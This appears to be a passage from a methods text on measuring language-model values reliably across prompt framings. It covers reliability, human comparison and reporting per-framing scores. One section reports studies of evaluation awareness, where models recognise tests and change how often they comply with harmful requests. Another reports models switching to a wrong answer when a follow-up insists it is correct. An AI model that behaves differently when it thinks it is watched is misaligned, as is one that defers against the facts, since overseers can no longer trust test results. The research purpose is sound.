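Recurrence is not enough to distinguish a faulty test from a tendency that depends on context, because a habit of answering "yes" also recurs. A second check keeps the context the same and changes the question's verbs, labels, answer format and scoring. GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for affirmative verdicts mostly disappeared when Huang changed the verbs, which suggests a fault in the form of the question. If a model favours reporting a nurse when it plays a manager but not when it plays a friend, and this difference persists with new stories, new role descriptions and free-form answers,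 the role is a better explanation.

| Reading | New items and runs | Same context, new surface | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty test | The pattern recurs | It changes or disappears | Results from a corrected or balanced test |
| Tendency that depends on context | The pattern recurs | It remains | A score for each context |
| No lasting tendency of this kind | The pattern does not recur | It does not recur | The observed answers, without a claim about a trait |

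These readings can apply to different parts of the same result. In the reverse-keying study, the models had no detectable lasting differences in neuroticism, but they did have a stable tendency to choose high or low numbers.

### How people respond to the same changes

An effect of framing does not prove that a model has no values, because people's judgments also change with framing. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They changed the descriptions to stress the good consequences, to describe the victims' suffering vividly, or to replace strangers with the decision-maker's family. For every scenario, they averaged over three forms of the question, two orders of the options and ten repeats, so ordinary formatting effects are unlikely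 to explain the results.

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. So did the 132 participants in a survey that used 20 of the scenarios. Their answers shifted most when the case involved family (12.2 points), followed by when it described vivid suffering (10.5) and when it stressed consequences (8.3). For most models, the largest shift came when the text stressed consequences.

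A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily react like them to the changes. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched the human verdict on only 35% of the original cases, but the sizes of its shifts under vivid suffering had a correlation of 0.61 with the human ones. For Llama-3.1-70B, agreement was 45% and the correlation was −0.12. These correlations are rough because, with 20 scenarios, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.72.

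The changes were morally relevant by design, so a shift is not an error in either group. The survey adds a standard of comparison. A model that ignored the family entirely would be more consistent than people but less like them. For changes that should not matter, models can compare much less favourably with people, as the reverse-keying study showed.

The survey cannot show whether individual people keep their positions relative to one another across versions of a scenario. Each participant saw only one version of each scenario, and Sauter and Schirmer combined all the answers into a single average respondent. To compare an ICC between models with one between people, researchers would have to give the same people several versions, ideally far enough apart in time that they do not remember their earlier answers.

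### Framings that reveal a test

Some framings state or hint that the model is being tested. If a model behaves differently under such a framing, the difference is a result to report, since a safety test is meant to predict behaviour outside the test.

Models can recognize a test from several kinds of cue. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists multiple-choice layouts, stiff, formal questions, made-up names, and benchmarks the model memorized in training. Outside evaluators have begun to treat this awareness as a limit on their work. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

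The widest measurement of the effect on behaviour comes from *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests in five framings and had a language model judge whether they complied. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. The rate fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. For some models, the rate changed by up to 44 percentage points. Cruder scoring can hide a framing effect as well as exaggerate one. When refusals were counted by keyword, only one of 140 combinations of model and framing showed a significant effect, compared with 21 when the language model judged the answers.

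On average, the "real situation" framing lowered compliance slightly more than the grader framing did. It should have raised compliance if models behave well only when they think they are being tested. Both framings may make the request seem more serious. That explanation fits a further experiment in which one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, flatly refused 16.5% of requests described as real and 10.7% of the same requests described as hypothetical. More ambiguous answers accounted for most of the drop in refusals, and the rate of clear compliance hardly changed.

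It is also unclear whether these models recognize tests or only the format tests usually have. Nayan and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and scored them by how often they would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.50. The best model scored 0.71, and people scored 0.82. In a second set of prompts, real requests could be formatted like a benchmark, and test requests could be casual. Gemma2-9B's score fell from 0.68 to 0.51 on this set, which suggests it had mostly been recognizing the format.

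Other studies have found smaller effects on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. The evidence supports testing each model separately, because a small average can hide a large effect in one model, and results from open models with at most 32 billion parameters may not hold for the largest ones.

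The stated purpose of a prompt is a fixed facet, so evaluators should report the difference between the 18.0% and the 13.2% separately. They can also cross the stated purpose with the format, as in the second set of prompts, to see which one the model reacts to. If every variant in a test is a multiple-choice question, the model's answers may agree closely across variants but still differ from its behavior with ordinary users.

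### What high agreement leaves open

High agreement across framings rules out some errors, but the score may still not measure what its name suggests. GPT-4o mini consistently disapproved of the beard-cutter because it ignored a word that mattered. According to Lin, training can also make a model endorse whichever questionnaire statements sound socially desirable. Its ratings of the statements then correlate, so the questionnaire appears to measure one trait very reliably when it mostly measures a tendency to give acceptable answers.

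Lin also asks whether the model has the attribute at all, which no agreement statistic can establish. Lin adopts the view of Borsboom and colleagues that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. A model may agree with "I worry about the future" in every wording, but worry in people involves experiencing time and having something to lose, and nobody has established either for current models. Evidence that the model has the attribute would have to come from elsewhere, such as tests of whether the score predicts what the model does in tasks where the attribute should matter.

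Reliability does limit how well a score can predict anything. Charles Spearman showed early in the twentieth century that measurement error weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If a values test has a reliability of 0.40 across framings, and the behaviour it should predict is measured without error, the observed correlation between them cannot be expected to exceed √0.40 = 0.63. If the measure of behaviour has a reliability of 0.80, the limit is √(0.40 × 0.80) = 0.57. For the four similar models, whose consistency was 0.18, the limit would be 0.43 even if behaviour were measured without error.

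A weak correlation may therefore reflect a weak relationship or unreliable measures. If test scores correlate at 0.30 with behaviour, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.80, the corrected estimate is 0.30/0.57 = 0.53. Hedge and colleagues found a similar change in their own data, where correction raised the correlation between two measures from the flanker task from 0.29 to 0.50. They warn that the corrected figure is itself an estimate that depends on three others, and they use it for illustration rather than as a test.

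The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If both use yes/no questions, a model's tendency to answer "yes" can push both scores in the same direction and raise the observed correlation. Using a different format for each measure avoids this.

Error also makes the difference between two groups look smaller when researchers express it in standard deviations, because error enlarges the standard deviation. Some researchers have written that reliability matters only for correlations, a mistake that *Clarifying the reliability paradox* corrects. If open and proprietary models truly differ by one standard deviation, a test with a reliability of 0.40 within each group will show a difference of about 0.63. The gap in points stays the same on average, which is another reason to report results in score units.

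### What evaluators can still claim

When agreement across framings is low, no single number can stand for all wordings, but narrower claims are still possible. The simplest is a separate score for each framing. In the example with similar models, D favoured reporting in 46%, 50% and 72% of its answers under the three framings. A company that will use only framing 2 needs only the 50% figure.

A range is useful to a reader who does not know which framing will apply. "Between 46% and 72% in the three framings tested" is accurate, as long as the evaluator does not imply that results from other framings must fall within that range.

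Evaluators can also report an average over a stated set of framings, alongside the result for each one. Awuni and colleagues did this when they tested seven open models on questions that the models had first answered correctly. A follow-up message then named a wrong option, either as a possible answer or as the correct one. Models chose the wrong option 30.4 percentage points more often when the message said it was correct, averaged over three phrasings of the message. The effects for the individual phrasings were 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points.

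The 95% interval for the average was 28.4 to 32.3 points when Awuni and colleagues resampled only the questions, and 20.7 to 42.0 when they also resampled the phrasings. They apply the first interval only to these three phrasings and treat the second as a rough check, because three phrasings cannot represent all others. In a separate test, a Twi paraphrase cut the rate at which Qwen3 chose the wrong option from 70.8% to 4.2%, which shows why this caution is needed.

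The direction of a difference can be reliable even if its size is not. In the comparison of an AI audiologist with human ones, the ICC for a single rater was only 0.57, but all four raters scored the AI higher, by 0.64 to 2.34 points on a five-point scale. The rater with the largest difference had scored only Chinese consultations, so both the rater's severity and the language may have affected the size of that difference. When any one rater was left out, the average difference was still 1.10 to 1.60 points. The ratings support the claim that the AI did better in these simulated consultations much more firmly than they support any exact figure for how much better.

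The same reasoning applies to the four similar models, despite their consistency of 0.18. D scored higher than A under every framing, by 6, 12 and 18 points. The average gap of 12 points is just above the minimum detectable difference for these dilemmas, which is 1.96 × √(2 × 48/3) = 11.1 points. If the evaluator had planned to compare A and D, this would be moderate evidence that D favours reporting more often. Three framings would agree on the direction by chance one time in four, so a few more framings would make the evidence much stronger. B and C differ by only 4 points on average and swap order under framing 3, so the evaluator should report them as too close to rank.
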